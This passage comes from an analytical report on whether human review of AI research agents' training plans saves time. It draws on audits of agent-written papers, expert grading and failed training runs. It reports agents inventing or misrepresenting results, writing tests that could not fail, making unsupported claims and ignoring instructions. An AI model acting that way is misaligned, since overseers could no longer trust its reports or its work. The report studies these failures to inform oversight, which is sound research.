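However, the flaw in the example would not count as fatal, because nobody would repeat or discard a run for finishing three days late. Even if every plan contained this flaw and the reviewer always found it, a two-day review would save only one day overall. The flaw would become fatal if one of the changes did serious harm at full scale, for example by making training unstable after several weeks.

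### From flawed papers to flawed plans

None of these audits measured q. They examined completed research, and a paper can fail because of something the agent wrote after the experiments ended. The agents also worked without the staff, internal tests and larger trial runs that a developer would normally use before committing most of its chips. Those checks should remove some of the flaws, but the audits don't show how many.

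The papers that Zhang and colleagues examined cost only about $9 each to produce, and an agent might do better with more resources. To test this, they had Codex use faster hardware to repeat the eight topics that required graphics chips. AI reviewers' average score for the papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. The test changed only the hardware, so it did not show what a developer could achieve with its larger budget and more experienced staff.

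The rates also depend on the task. The problems in *Into the Unknown* came from the natural sciences and related computing, not from the training of language models. Liu and colleagues cite another benchmark, SciIntegrity-Bench, on which 34.2% of 231 runs failed or produced flawed work. Its designers deliberately built dilemmas that put research integrity under pressure, so that rate is weak evidence of how often agents err in ordinary work.

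Other differences could cause the audits to underestimate how common errors are in large training projects. Most of the experiments were small enough for a single machine, so they could not reveal faults that appear only when a run uses thousands of chips. A large training plan also depends on many experiments, any of which could contain an error.

In the earlier example, review stops saving time if q is below 7.4%, and whether q is that low depends heavily on these unknowns. Suppose each plan rested on one experiment, and half of those experiments were underpowered, as in the 117 papers. For q to reach 7.4%, about 15% of the underpowered experiments would have to get past the developer's other checks and ruin the run. A careful developer's rate might be far lower. But if a plan rested on ten experiments, each with an independent 1% chance of introducing a fatal flaw that got past the checks,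 q would be about 9.6%.

### Whether newer models make fewer errors

Beel and colleagues found wrong or invented numbers in four of seven papers in 2025. In October 2026, *Into the Unknown* reported that 114 of 135 papers failed its integrity check. These figures do not show whether agents have improved, because the later agents faced harder problems and a stricter standard.

The comparison within *Into the Unknown* is fairer because every agent had the same 15 problems and the same judge. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 passed the integrity check on none of the problems, while the later Opus 5.5 passed it on four. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed it on six, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, passed it on 11.

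That points to rapid improvement, but 15 problems is a small sample, and part of the gap between six and 11 could be chance. Astra was also judging its own papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used a second judge, which ranked the companies' agents in the same order, but this does not confirm the gain from Sol to Astra, because OpenAI makes both.

Some errors also seem to decline faster than others. Fei and colleagues found invented results in three of 100 runs with Opus 4.8 and 36 of 100 with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. But unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems, and so were shortcuts such as tests that could not fail. In *RECLAIM*, stronger agents were no less likely to measure the wrong artifact. If the pattern holds, newer models will invent fewer results but still make some of the errors that could mislead a training decision.

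Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a weakness measured in one model does not predict what the next one will be unable to do. They cite tests that researchers have repeated with later models. On the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, in which agents try to reproduce published results, the top score in 2024 was 21%, and a late-2025 model scored 78%. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the top score rose from 17% to 64% between October 2024 and February 2026. These scores show that agents can do more of the work, but they don't measure how accurately agents report it.

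The pair also had groups of agents work on problems in optimisation theory and the physical sciences, mostly using newer models. They have found no major scientific error in the output they have checked so far, but expect a full review to take months. In the stricter test by Lee and colleagues, even Astra failed the integrity check on four of its 15 papers, and none of the 15 met all the conditions the scientists had set.

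## What experts find when they judge or steer research agents

An auditor who compares a paper with the agent's files can catch a false number, but a paper that matches its files can still rest on an experiment that no specialist would have approved. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures by having scientists grade agents' answers to questions the scientists had spent months on themselves.

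### Two questions with unpublished answers

In a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central question of an unpublished paper and writes its own paper without seeing the original. The original authors then grade the result as they would a conference submission.

The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One is about whether researchers can split a language model's personality, or persona, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal numbers. The other is about an alarm that warns users when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, has become less accurate because new data differ from the examples it was given.

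Each agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had graphics chips for experiments, full web access and $3,000 of API credit to pay for using the model. It could also give narrower jobs to subagents, which are separate AI sessions. The researchers extended the five-day deadline by a day because both agents had submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer rated "Weak Reject". The researchers also fixed a software bug and asked for a clearer rewrite, but gave no help specific to either question.

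David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute rejected the persona paper, giving it 2 out of 6, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto rejected the TabPFN paper, giving it 1, the lowest possible score. Africa objected that the agent had hand-picked five traits and measured them mainly by counting words associated with each. It had also trained the model on text full of such words, so the count could rise without any deeper change in behaviour. Nguyen objected that the agent had tried only a few warning signals from inside TabPFN and concluded from their failure that no such signal could work.

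Both were impressed by the literature reviews and the engineering. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, and one repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. The low scores are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that none of their 117 agent-written papers reached the standard of a top venue.

### How the two runs went wrong

Both authors thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues identify five later failures. The last column of the table is inferred from their account, because no reviewer could redirect the research.

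| Failure | What happened | When a reviewer could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what good research requires | Both agents dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data | Before the agent scaled up its experiments |
| Little creativity in repairing a weak design | AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, and the agents added caveats or narrowed their claims | After the first AI review |
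| Failure to leave a dead end | One agent dismissed six approaches in 14 hours and never changed course, with over 100 hours left | During the run |
| Poor sense of time and budget | One agent spent just over a third of its API credit, the other about 40% | During the run |
| Ignored instructions | Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit | When the agent submitted its draft |

A reviewer who saw only the initial plans would probably have approved them. The persona agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. It got some encouraging results from one, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Approving a plan offers little protection if the agent can then abandon it, so a sign-off rule would need to require new approval after a major change.

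A better time for review was when the persona agent was about to repeat a negative finding on larger models, at about seven GPU-hours (hours of one graphics chip's time) per repetition. By then, a reviewer could probably have seen the hand-picked traits and the word counts. This is the study's closest equivalent to a sign-off before a large training run. But Africa was grading a finished paper, and a reviewer with only the plan might have noticed less.

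The TabPFN paper contained flaws that would also matter in a training plan. The agent compared its alarm with its own version of a rival method, although the original code was public, and a poor copy could have made the alarm look better than it was. The alarm scored 0.76 on data the agent had altered artificially but only 0.60 on real changes, where 0.5 is chance. A developer who relied on the artificial test would have overestimated how well the alarm detects real changes.

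Other criticisms matter less to a developer. A conference can reject a paper for lack of originality, but a developer can use an unoriginal change to a training recipe if it works. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research like this.

The agents dealt better with false reports. The researchers found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which was instructed to double-check its subagents' work, caught all five before the final draft. These errors would not count toward a human reviewer's benefit in the break-even formula, because an automated check had already caught them. The researchers also read the agents' code and raw model calls and found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. The serious problems that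 reached the authors were mostly poor choices of data and evidence.

### A second model and the limits of the study

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex to see whether the agent software had caused the earlier problems. Sol's experiments were again too small to support its conclusions, and it made no original contribution. It did find a real dataset whose data had changed over time or place, whereas the Opus agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

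Sol made the opposite mistake with its budget. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money testing hypotheses before it began to scale up a candidate solution. A person who had to approve each large share of the budget could have caught this early, without special knowledge of TabPFN.

The researchers had also asked Claude Fable 5 to redesign the software used in the Opus runs so that the failures seen in earlier pilot runs would not recur. Fable 5 gave too much weight to a single example, made sweeping changes and did not fix the main problems.

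Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its overconfident negative conclusion. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they acknowledge that this view could have influenced the study's design and interpretation. They plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no results appear to be public yet. Fable 5 may be a poor test of what AI can do, because Anthropic limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

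Blind reviewers would not necessarily have been more reliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. AI judges can be far more generous than the original authors were. The most lenient one that Kirgis and colleagues used, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended acceptance for early drafts of work that the human authors later rejected. *ScientistTwo* (2026), which describes another research agent, reports that 72.1% of that agent's papers met the same tool's acceptance standard.

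The study also included a small test of whether people can predict how a run will fail, as a sign-off reviewer must. Twelve collaborators made forecasts before the experiments. Their estimates of the chance that the authors would give a paper at least a "weak accept" ranged from 10% or less to 95%, with a median of 30%. Ten of the 12 correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts, but nine of the 11 who answered another question wrongly expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The forecasters knew how the agent software worked but had not seen the research questions, so a reviewer with a detailed plan should do better.

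### Trials of human steering

In other studies, people have helped to direct the research. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement*, describe PaperClaw, a research agent that a person can interrupt and redirect at any stage. They used Claude to score one paper that PaperClaw had written alone and one that a person had steered. In the text they report a tie at 7.0 out of 10, but their table gives the autonomous paper 6.5.

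The two papers were on different topics, so both figures are weak evidence about steering. The papers scored the same on soundness and experimental rigour, the qualities that matter most in a training plan, and differed most in clarity.

Ye and colleagues suggest that steering mainly helps when a run has stalled. They cite a separate autonomous draft that contained no measured results and scored 3.0. But they did not compare it with a steered version of the same project, so the benefit for stalled runs is a plausible guess.

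*AutoResearchClaw* argues for a few well-placed human interventions and tests this by comparing seven levels of human involvement on ten machine-learning topics. Targeted input produced better results than full autonomy or approval at every step. However, people in the targeted setting also helped develop hypotheses and write the paper, so they did more than a reviewer who approves or rejects a plan.

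The paper also cites Agent Laboratory, a 2025 research agent whose developers reported better results when people took part at every stage. Both findings can be true, since frequent involvement can be better than none but worse than a few well-chosen interventions.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) report the clearest effect of human direction in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They used an agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to build benchmarks, or sets of test problems, that other agents would find difficult. An AI judge rejected benchmarks that were invalid or impossible to solve. The table shows three models' scores on a benchmark about whether a scientist's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Lower scores mean a harder benchmark. Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, took no part in building the benchmark.

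| Human input before the run | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent chose its own subject) | 90 | 84 | 80 |
| One-sentence goal | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 |
| Detailed specification and selected sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 |

The one-sentence goal made little difference, while the detailed specification cut scores by roughly 40% to 50%. But the specification came with source material that the unaided agent did not have, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the person's judgement and how much from the sources. The effect also varied between benchmarks with the same level of human input. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 on the unaided agent's benchmark, compared with 65.9 on the one in the table and 84.4 on another with the same human input.

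Another experiment by Li and colleagues was closer to a controlled test. An agent was building a benchmark from training code with bugs that lower a model's performance without crashing the program. After five rounds, the problems were still too easy, so the researchers split the project into two copies. In one, a person told the agent to set longer jobs, use complete source files and test how the repaired code behaved. In the other, the agent continued alone. The guided benchmark was harder. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on it and 88.1 on the unguided one, and the gap was wider for Nemotron, which scored 48.8 and 83.8.

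Both copies had the same history, so the gap is better evidence that the advice helped. But this was a single project, and the person had seen five rounds of results before giving advice, an advantage that a reviewer who approves a plan before it runs does not have.

Agents can also ignore good advice. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026) had agents build a search tool that matches telecom fault reports with documents describing the solution. In some runs, their instructions described techniques that human engineers had used in their best system, such as combining several models, but no agent tried any of them.

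The researchers had more success when they built choices into the task, either by giving teams of agents separate areas to explore or by putting the options into the code as settings. The agents then looked beyond routine adjustments such as the learning rate. A reviewer's written comments may therefore have little effect unless the agent must change the plan before the run can start.

The agents' best tool ranked a correct document first for 34.3% of queries, compared with 38.0% for the engineers' best system. The agent project took ten weeks and the engineers' work about ten months. Min and colleagues warn that the comparison is not controlled, because the agents started with data, code and tests that people had prepared. People also had to deal with agents that stopped early, repeated experiments or left computing power unused.

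More experiments did not guarantee a better result. One team of agents ran 132 experiments and reached only 26.5%, while the single agent that built the best tool ran 17. A reviewer might have saved compute by stopping the team early, though the researchers did not test this.

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that collaboration under human control is the most reliable way to use these systems. The steering trials give that view some support, but their results concern paper quality and benchmark difficulty and do not show whether human input produced a valid result sooner.

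### What developers report about their own agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines agents' work inside the company and estimates each task's difficulty by how long a person would need to complete it. Among the 4–8 hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months, more than half involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to assess the tasks and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. The report concludes that agents still need significant human steering to succeed, especially on complex tasks.

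The figure does not show how many of these tasks would have failed without help, because an intervention could correct a serious mistake or just add a detail the researcher had forgotten to mention. Comparing success rates with and without interventions would not show this either. Researchers are more likely to step in when a task is going badly, so steering could appear harmful even if it helped.

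People also have limited time to supervise agents. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Even if staff had spent all their time supervising, they would have had only about 2.6 hours for each eight-hour agent-workday. OpenAI says people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Those decisions are closer to sign-off than interventions in a short task, but OpenAI gives no figure for how often people reject a plan or turn out to be right.

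The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "led", 26%, is even less informative about the value of review, because there is no unsupervised work to compare it with. It would be more useful to know how often the human supervisors rejected Claude's output, and how often a rejection prevented a failed run.

### Why steering and sign-off need separate evidence

A person who steers an agent can wait for results and then suggest a new idea. A sign-off reviewer sees only the plan and any trial results, and can approve the plan, reject it or ask for changes. The reviewer also has to examine every plan, including the sound ones, while the person steering can concentrate on projects that seem to be in trouble. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence about how often a reviewer would catch flawed plans, or how much time would be lost when a reviewer rejected sound ones.

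Good steering could weaken the argument for sign-off because, like monitoring, it reduces the time lost to a missed flaw. It is a better substitute in a series of short experiments than in a large training run, where a mistake in the data may force staff to start again.

The detailed specifications in the study by Li and colleagues are closer to sign-off in timing, because the person contributed before the agent began. But that person wrote much of the plan, and a reviewer who reads an agent's plan might contribute less.

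### The trial that would settle the question

No published study appears to have randomly assigned agents' plans to human review and measured the time saved. A developer could do this by taking plans that had passed its automated checks, sending a random half to a reviewer and starting the rest immediately. It would then record how long each plan took from submission to a valid result, including time spent waiting for review, reworking the plan and repeating failed runs.

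Staff would need to define a valid result in advance, and whoever judged the results should not know which plans had been reviewed. Rejected plans would have to stay in the reviewed group, because leaving them out could make review look faster than it was. Random assignment would prevent another bias, since managers who chose which plans to review would probably pick the riskiest.

Such a trial can run within a working review system. *AI for Auto-Research* describes a randomised study at ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference, in which AI feedback improved the quality of human reviews in 89% of cases without affecting acceptance rates. That study measured review quality, but a developer could use the same method to measure time.

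The main difficulty is the number of plans. For an 80% chance of detecting a real saving at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × (s₁² + s₂²) ÷ d²

Here d is the average number of days saved, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the days lost without and with review. In the earlier example, d is 0.775, s₁ is 18.0 and s₂ is 13.1, so each group would need about 6,500 plans. The number is so large because most plans lose little or no time, while a few lose 60 days. Ordinary differences in how long projects take would raise the number further.

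No developer could do 13,000 two-month training runs for a trial. But the calculation depends only on the proportions, so it also applies to smaller experiments in which a fatal flaw wastes 30 hours, a review takes one hour and a false rejection wastes two and a half. Agents might be able to run enough of these experiments, though the reviews alone would take more than 800 workdays. A trial limited to risky plans would need far fewer plans. If 30% of them had fatal flaws, about 200 in each group would be enough.

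A developer could also measure the detection rate without delaying anything, by having reviewers record a verdict on each plan and then running every experiment regardless. The results would show which warnings were right and which flaws the reviewers missed. If 10% of plans had fatal flaws and reviewers found half of them, about 960 plans would be enough to estimate the detection rate to within ten percentage points. The same data would show how often reviewers rejected sound plans. However, small experiments could not show how well reviewers spot faults that appear only at full scale.

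The persona project could serve as a small pilot. Kirgis and colleagues have released its logs, so specialists who have not seen the finished paper could read what the agent planned before each expensive step and decide whether they would have let it continue.

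## What failed and flawed training runs have cost

The break-even example assumed that a missed fatal flaw wastes 60 days of a large training run. Few records exist to test that figure, because developers seldom publish accounts of runs that went wrong, and most information about the worst failures comes from journalists' unnamed sources. The known cases range from stops of a few minutes to projects that fell short after months of training, and a reviewer could have prevented only some of them.

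### What a large run costs

Most published training costs are outsiders' estimates. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's computing power, contains some of the newest for individual models. It puts GPT-4.5's pre-training (the text-prediction stage) at about $200 million and its total slightly below that of xAI's Grok 4.

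| Run | Cost or size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million H100-hours | Disclosed by OpenAI |
| GPT-4.5 | About $200 million, or slightly under $500 million | Estimates by Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | About $500 million | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| A six-month run for OpenAI's Orion project | About $500 million | Estimate by the Wall Street Journal |

Epoch AI assumed that the GPT-4.5 training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the low figures gives about $130 million and multiplying the high ones gives about $1.2 billion, though neither extreme is likely. At the same hourly prices, training gpt-oss-120b would have cost only $3 million to $6 million.

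Total spending has risen sharply since those runs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show what any one run cost.

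A six-month run with a budget of $500 million costs about $2.7 million a day. A two-day review would cost about $5.5 million if the chips stood idle, and a flaw that wasted 60 days would cost about $164 million. The flaw would cost 30 times as much as the review, the same ratio as 60 days to two. More expensive chips therefore don't make review more worthwhile by themselves, because they raise the costs of waiting and of failure in the same proportion.

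### Hardware faults

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the training run for the largest Llama 3 model, on about 16,000 H100 chips, stopped unexpectedly 419 times over a 54-day period, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of these stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, such as broken chips.

Each stop lost little time, because software usually restarted the job from a recent saved copy. Meta reports that the run did useful work more than 90% of the time, so it lost less than 5.4 days in total. Even if the unexpected stops caused all of that loss, each one lost less than 20 minutes on average.

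A reviewer could check that a plan saves copies of the model often and that staff have tried restoring one, even though no reviewer could have predicted which chip would fail. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), an account of training a model with 120 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), reports that the copy saved at step 3,009 was unreadable. The next stage of training started from step 2,909 instead, losing 100 steps, or about 3% of the work so far. If the previous usable copy had been 1,000 steps old, the loss would have been ten times as large.

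*BootSeer* (2025), a study of how long industrial training jobs take to start, describes runs in which the loss suddenly rises for unknown reasons. The loss measures the model's prediction errors, and training is supposed to reduce it. Engineers stop the run, return to a copy of the model saved while the loss was still falling, and restart several times as they look for the fault.

### Numerical bugs that appear only at scale

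In a recorded discussion of GPT-4.5, OpenAI staff described a long search for a bug. The run crashed only once every hundred or thousand steps, so engineers could easily have ignored the problem. They also had several other open bugs with symptoms that seemed unrelated.

The team voted on the most likely cause. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes that quotes the recording, reports that the correct answer received the fewest votes. The cause was a fault in torch.sum, a function for adding numbers in PyTorch, the software library that OpenAI and many other developers use. An engineer found it by reading the code and noticing that OpenAI's run used a code path that most users never reach. Correcting one line fixed all the outstanding bugs.

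*Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026) explains that torch.sum accessed the wrong part of the computer's memory, but only with certain patterns of data. The team first suspected OpenAI's own, more complicated code, which was reasonable because OpenAI used PyTorch's version only for minor operations.

The recording implies that training continued during the search, though the staff do not say so directly in the quoted passages. They describe making progress throughout a run despite unresolved issues, and changing the system along the way. The time lost to the bug and the damage to the model are unclear. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* says the bug caused "silent correctness failures", meaning wrong results without an error message, which could be worse than crashes.

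A reviewer reading the plan would almost certainly have missed this bug. Specialists who could see the symptoms ranked the true cause last. A person eventually solved the problem by reading code, but only after the run had visibly gone wrong.

One member of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team said a run was very unlikely to start without bugs, and another said the team almost always launched with many unresolved issues to avoid unreasonable delays. About half of the signs that worried the team during training turned out to be harmless. A reviewer who demanded a plan without known problems would have blocked GPT-4.5 indefinitely. To save time, the reviewer would have had to distinguish fatal problems from those that staff could fix during the run.

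GPT-4 may have had a more damaging numerical bug, but the claim is unconfirmed. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, repeats it from a conversation with an unnamed person. The bug allegedly arose when chips added their results together in a 16-bit number format, which becomes less precise as numbers grow.

Above 2,048, the standard 16-bit format can represent only even whole numbers. A program that adds 1 to 2,048 can't store 2,049, so it rounds the result back to 2,048. If it added up 10,000 ones, one at a time, the total would stop at 2,048, about a fifth of the correct total. (The notes give the stopping point as 1,024, which would be about a tenth.) A small test might never reach numbers large enough to reveal the problem.

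If this account is right, a specialist could have caught the fault before the run, because someone chooses the number format in advance. Reviewers had no such clue to the torch.sum bug, so it would have been harder to prevent, even though the two errors can look equally obscure once training has started.

### Design and data choices

*No Second Run* (2026), from SII and Xinxu AI, documents design and data faults in unusual detail. The team first trained two pilot versions of its model, stopping them at one trillion and three trillion tokens, or fragments of text. It then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 11.8 trillion tokens. The pilots used about a quarter of the tokens in all three runs, but they were not simply waste, because the team intended them to expose problems.

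The model is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In the first pilot, a strong penalty for uneven workloads kept them almost equal, which may have stopped the experts from specialising. In the second pilot, the average workload looked normal even though two of the 48 layers were badly unbalanced.

Other faults came from the training data. The pilot models produced advertisements, a string resembling a secret access key and many versions of the same division problem. The team traced the advertisements to web pages it had not filtered well enough, the string to uncleaned configuration files, and the division problems to synthetic data (AI-written training text) made with instructions that allowed too little variety.

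Together, the changes that followed allowed the main run to roughly match the second pilot's score with about a third of the training. The main run averaged 56.83 on 22 benchmarks after one trillion tokens, while the second pilot had scored 56.48 after three trillion.

If the team had used the second pilot's recipe for the full run, it might not have crashed, and staff might never have learned how much training they had wasted. However, the team changed data and settings together, so the gain cannot be attributed to any single correction. Some of the gain may also have come from improvements that a reviewer looking for mistakes would not have suggested.

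A reviewer who read samples of the web pages could probably have spotted the advertisements, and one who read the instructions for the synthetic data might have realized how similar the results would be. The unbalanced layers were harder to foresee. The team cut the balancing penalty to a hundredth of its original value and the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, to less than a fifth. Even with these and other changes, one of the two layers became badly unbalanced again later in the main run.

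The software that feeds data to the model also had a fault. It did not keep the data in its previous order if the team resumed training with the work divided differently among the chips. A reviewer might have thought to ask about this, but the natural way to answer would be to run a test.

The main run also shows how a reviewer could stop sound work by mistake. Between 4.1 trillion and 7 trillion tokens, the model's average benchmark score stayed near 61, which could have persuaded managers that training had stopped helping. The team then briefly trained saved copies from this period on worked examples. Their average score on a different set of benchmarks rose from 65.3 for the earliest copy to 66.8 for the latest. The team did not repeat these tests with different random starting points, so chance may explain part of the rise.

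Some design faults only slow a run down. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) summarises problems in the training of Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters. Correcting a mismatch between number formats in the router made training 13.7% faster. For a run that would take 60 days with this fault, fixing it before the start would save about seven days.

A data-loading fault also made Solar Open take more than eight hours to start. On a cluster that stopped as often as Meta's, a job with that fault would have spent nearly three-quarters of its time restarting. A reviewer who considered the start-up time together with the expected number of stops could have seen that a seemingly minor delay would ruin the schedule.

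The notes on Patel's website contain two more unconfirmed claims about design faults, both in mixture-of-experts models. One is a rumour that Meta let the experts in Llama 4 choose their tokens during training. A later token could then affect which expert handled an earlier one, so the model would learn from information it would not have in use. According to the notes, Google's Gemini 2 Pro had a related problem because overloaded experts did not process some tokens. If these accounts are accurate, a knowledgeable reviewer could have objected before training began, because both problems follow from the chosen method.

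Faults in reward scoring can last longer. The faults behind OpenAI's goblins and Anthropic's exposed reasoning each affected several models. Value The Markets' *Understanding the Recent AI Grading Issues at OpenAI* reports that OpenAI also found scoring errors that rewarded or penalised models' written reasoning. These errors reportedly affected less than 3.8% of samples in the worst-affected models.

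That report is second-hand and unconfirmed. It also says that OpenAI found no serious harm to the models' ability to express their reasoning, so the errors apparently did not cause the company to lose a run, unlike some of the configuration errors that preceded the training halts of 2026.

### Disappointing results

In December 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Orion, OpenAI's project to build GPT-5, was behind schedule and over budget. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* summarises the account. OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, each lasting months. New problems arose each time, and the model fell short of researchers' hopes. A six-month run cost about half a billion dollars, according to public and private estimates. OpenAI did not disclose the figure.

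TechSpot, also summarising the Journal, says that the first of OpenAI's two runs was slower than expected, which suggested that a full-scale run would take an extremely long time. OpenAI therefore learned of the problem before committing to a larger run, which is the purpose of a trial run. For this reason, the two runs together should not be counted as a billion-dollar loss.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, calling it its "largest and best model for chat yet" (*Introducing GPT‑4.5*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that it cost customers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and that OpenAI had not decided whether to keep offering it to developers in the long term.

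Whether GPT-4.5 was a failure depends on the goal. Microsoft had expected GPT-5 by the middle of 2024 but got GPT-4.5 more than half a year later. OpenAI's staff said in the recording that users liked the model much more than the team had expected, though they had an obvious interest in presenting it well. They also said that the project took hundreds of people and almost all of the company's effort. Estimates of chip rental costs don't include that work.

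GPT-4.5 disappointed partly because new training methods emerged, which a reviewer could hardly have foreseen. Epoch AI thinks the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. At about that time, according to Epoch AI, researchers developed new ways of training models to reason after pre-training. By its rough estimate, these could match the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, so a plan that looked sensible in May was inefficient by the autumn. OpenAI used the approach on a smaller model and released the result as GPT-5 in August 2025.

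Another reason, the Journal reported, was that there might not be enough data in the world to make Orion as capable as OpenAI wanted. This was easier to anticipate, and a reviewer could have raised it at the start. But OpenAI had prepared for a year and, according to Hamamoto, used large trial runs to add new methods one at a time to a design it already trusted. After that much preparation, one more person reading the plan might have added little.

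Arrakis, an earlier OpenAI model, is a similar case, though reports give less detail. The Information reported that engineers began work on it in late 2022, hoping to run ChatGPT more cheaply. By mid-2023 OpenAI had scrapped the launch because the model did not run as efficiently as expected. Fortune (2023) added that this reportedly disappointed some Microsoft executives.

Both articles rely on people who spoke to The Information, and neither gives the cost of the work. The project lasted about half a year, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that time went into large runs. A reviewer might have asked for an early measurement of the design's efficiency, but this would not have helped if the inefficiency became visible only in a large model.

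### How much of this a reviewer could prevent

The cases fall into four groups by what went wrong, though some could belong to two. The grouping uses hindsight that a reviewer would not have had.

| Group | Example of the loss | What a reviewer could do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware faults | Llama 3: under 20 minutes per stop | Check that saved copies are frequent and usable |
| Numerical bugs that appear only at scale | GPT-4.5: unknown | Question risky settings, but find few hidden bugs |
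| Design or data choices | Second pilot in *No Second Run*: about three times the training for a similar score | Read data samples and challenge the method |
| Disappointing results | Orion: months of delay | Ask for a cheaper test first |

None of these cases documents a run that lost 60 days to a flaw that a reviewer would clearly have caught. The second pilot comes closest, because a full run on its recipe could have wasted most of its training. But the team found the problems during the pilot, partly by looking at the model's outputs. Developers are also more likely to describe runs that ended well, so the worst losses may be missing from the public record.

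Whether review saves time depends as much on the mix of flaws as on the reviewer's skill. Suppose a reviewer finds 70% of fatal design and data flaws but only 10% of fatal numerical bugs. If the two kinds are equally common, the reviewer catches 40% of fatal flaws overall, just above the 37% at which review broke even in the earlier example. If two-thirds of fatal flaws are numerical bugs, the rate falls to 30%, and the same reviewer takes more of the developer's time than they save.

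### Where the computing budget goes

Final training runs take up a small part of developers' spending on computing for research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies, counting as final only the runs that directly produced released models.

| Company | Research and development compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
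|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. All the shares are estimates. The two Chinese companies disclosed their total spending when they went public, but OpenAI's total comes from investor documents that journalists saw in September 2024. It includes projections for the last months of that year, and Epoch AI warns against treating it as completely reliable.

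If flaws wasted 10% of the money in every category and reviewers could have prevented half of that waste, reviewing the final runs would have saved OpenAI about $25 million in 2024. Reviewing everything else would have saved about $225 million more. On these assumptions, a sign-off rule that covered only final runs would miss nine-tenths of the possible savings.

Reviewing every experiment would still be a mistake, as the half-day example showed, so the best candidates for review are the most expensive experiments. Suppose a reviewer needs only half a day for a trial run, a false rejection wastes one day, and the other figures in the break-even example stay the same. The review would then save time whenever a missed flaw would waste more than about 11 days, compared with 44.5 days for the two-day review.

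The published split does not show how much of the spending goes on experiments that large. The experiments probably include some very large runs, because a full-scale run that a company abandoned would count as an experiment here. Under that definition, "final runs" include successes and partial successes like GPT-4.5, while runs that failed completely are in the other 90%.

Money is also an imperfect measure of the computing involved. Denain and Wu note that chips spend more time idle during experiments than during final runs, because staff wait between jobs, restart failed ones and look for bugs. Slow sign-off would add to that idle time unless other work was ready to use the chips.

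The sums at stake have grown since 2024. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about equally between serving customers and R&D. If OpenAI split the $50 billion planned for 2026 the same way, and final runs still took a tenth of the R&D share, it would spend about $2.5 billion on final runs and $22.5 billion on the work leading up to them. These estimates rely on old proportions, which may have changed. But unless they have changed a great deal, reviewers could save more compute by checking the largest trial runs as well as the final run.

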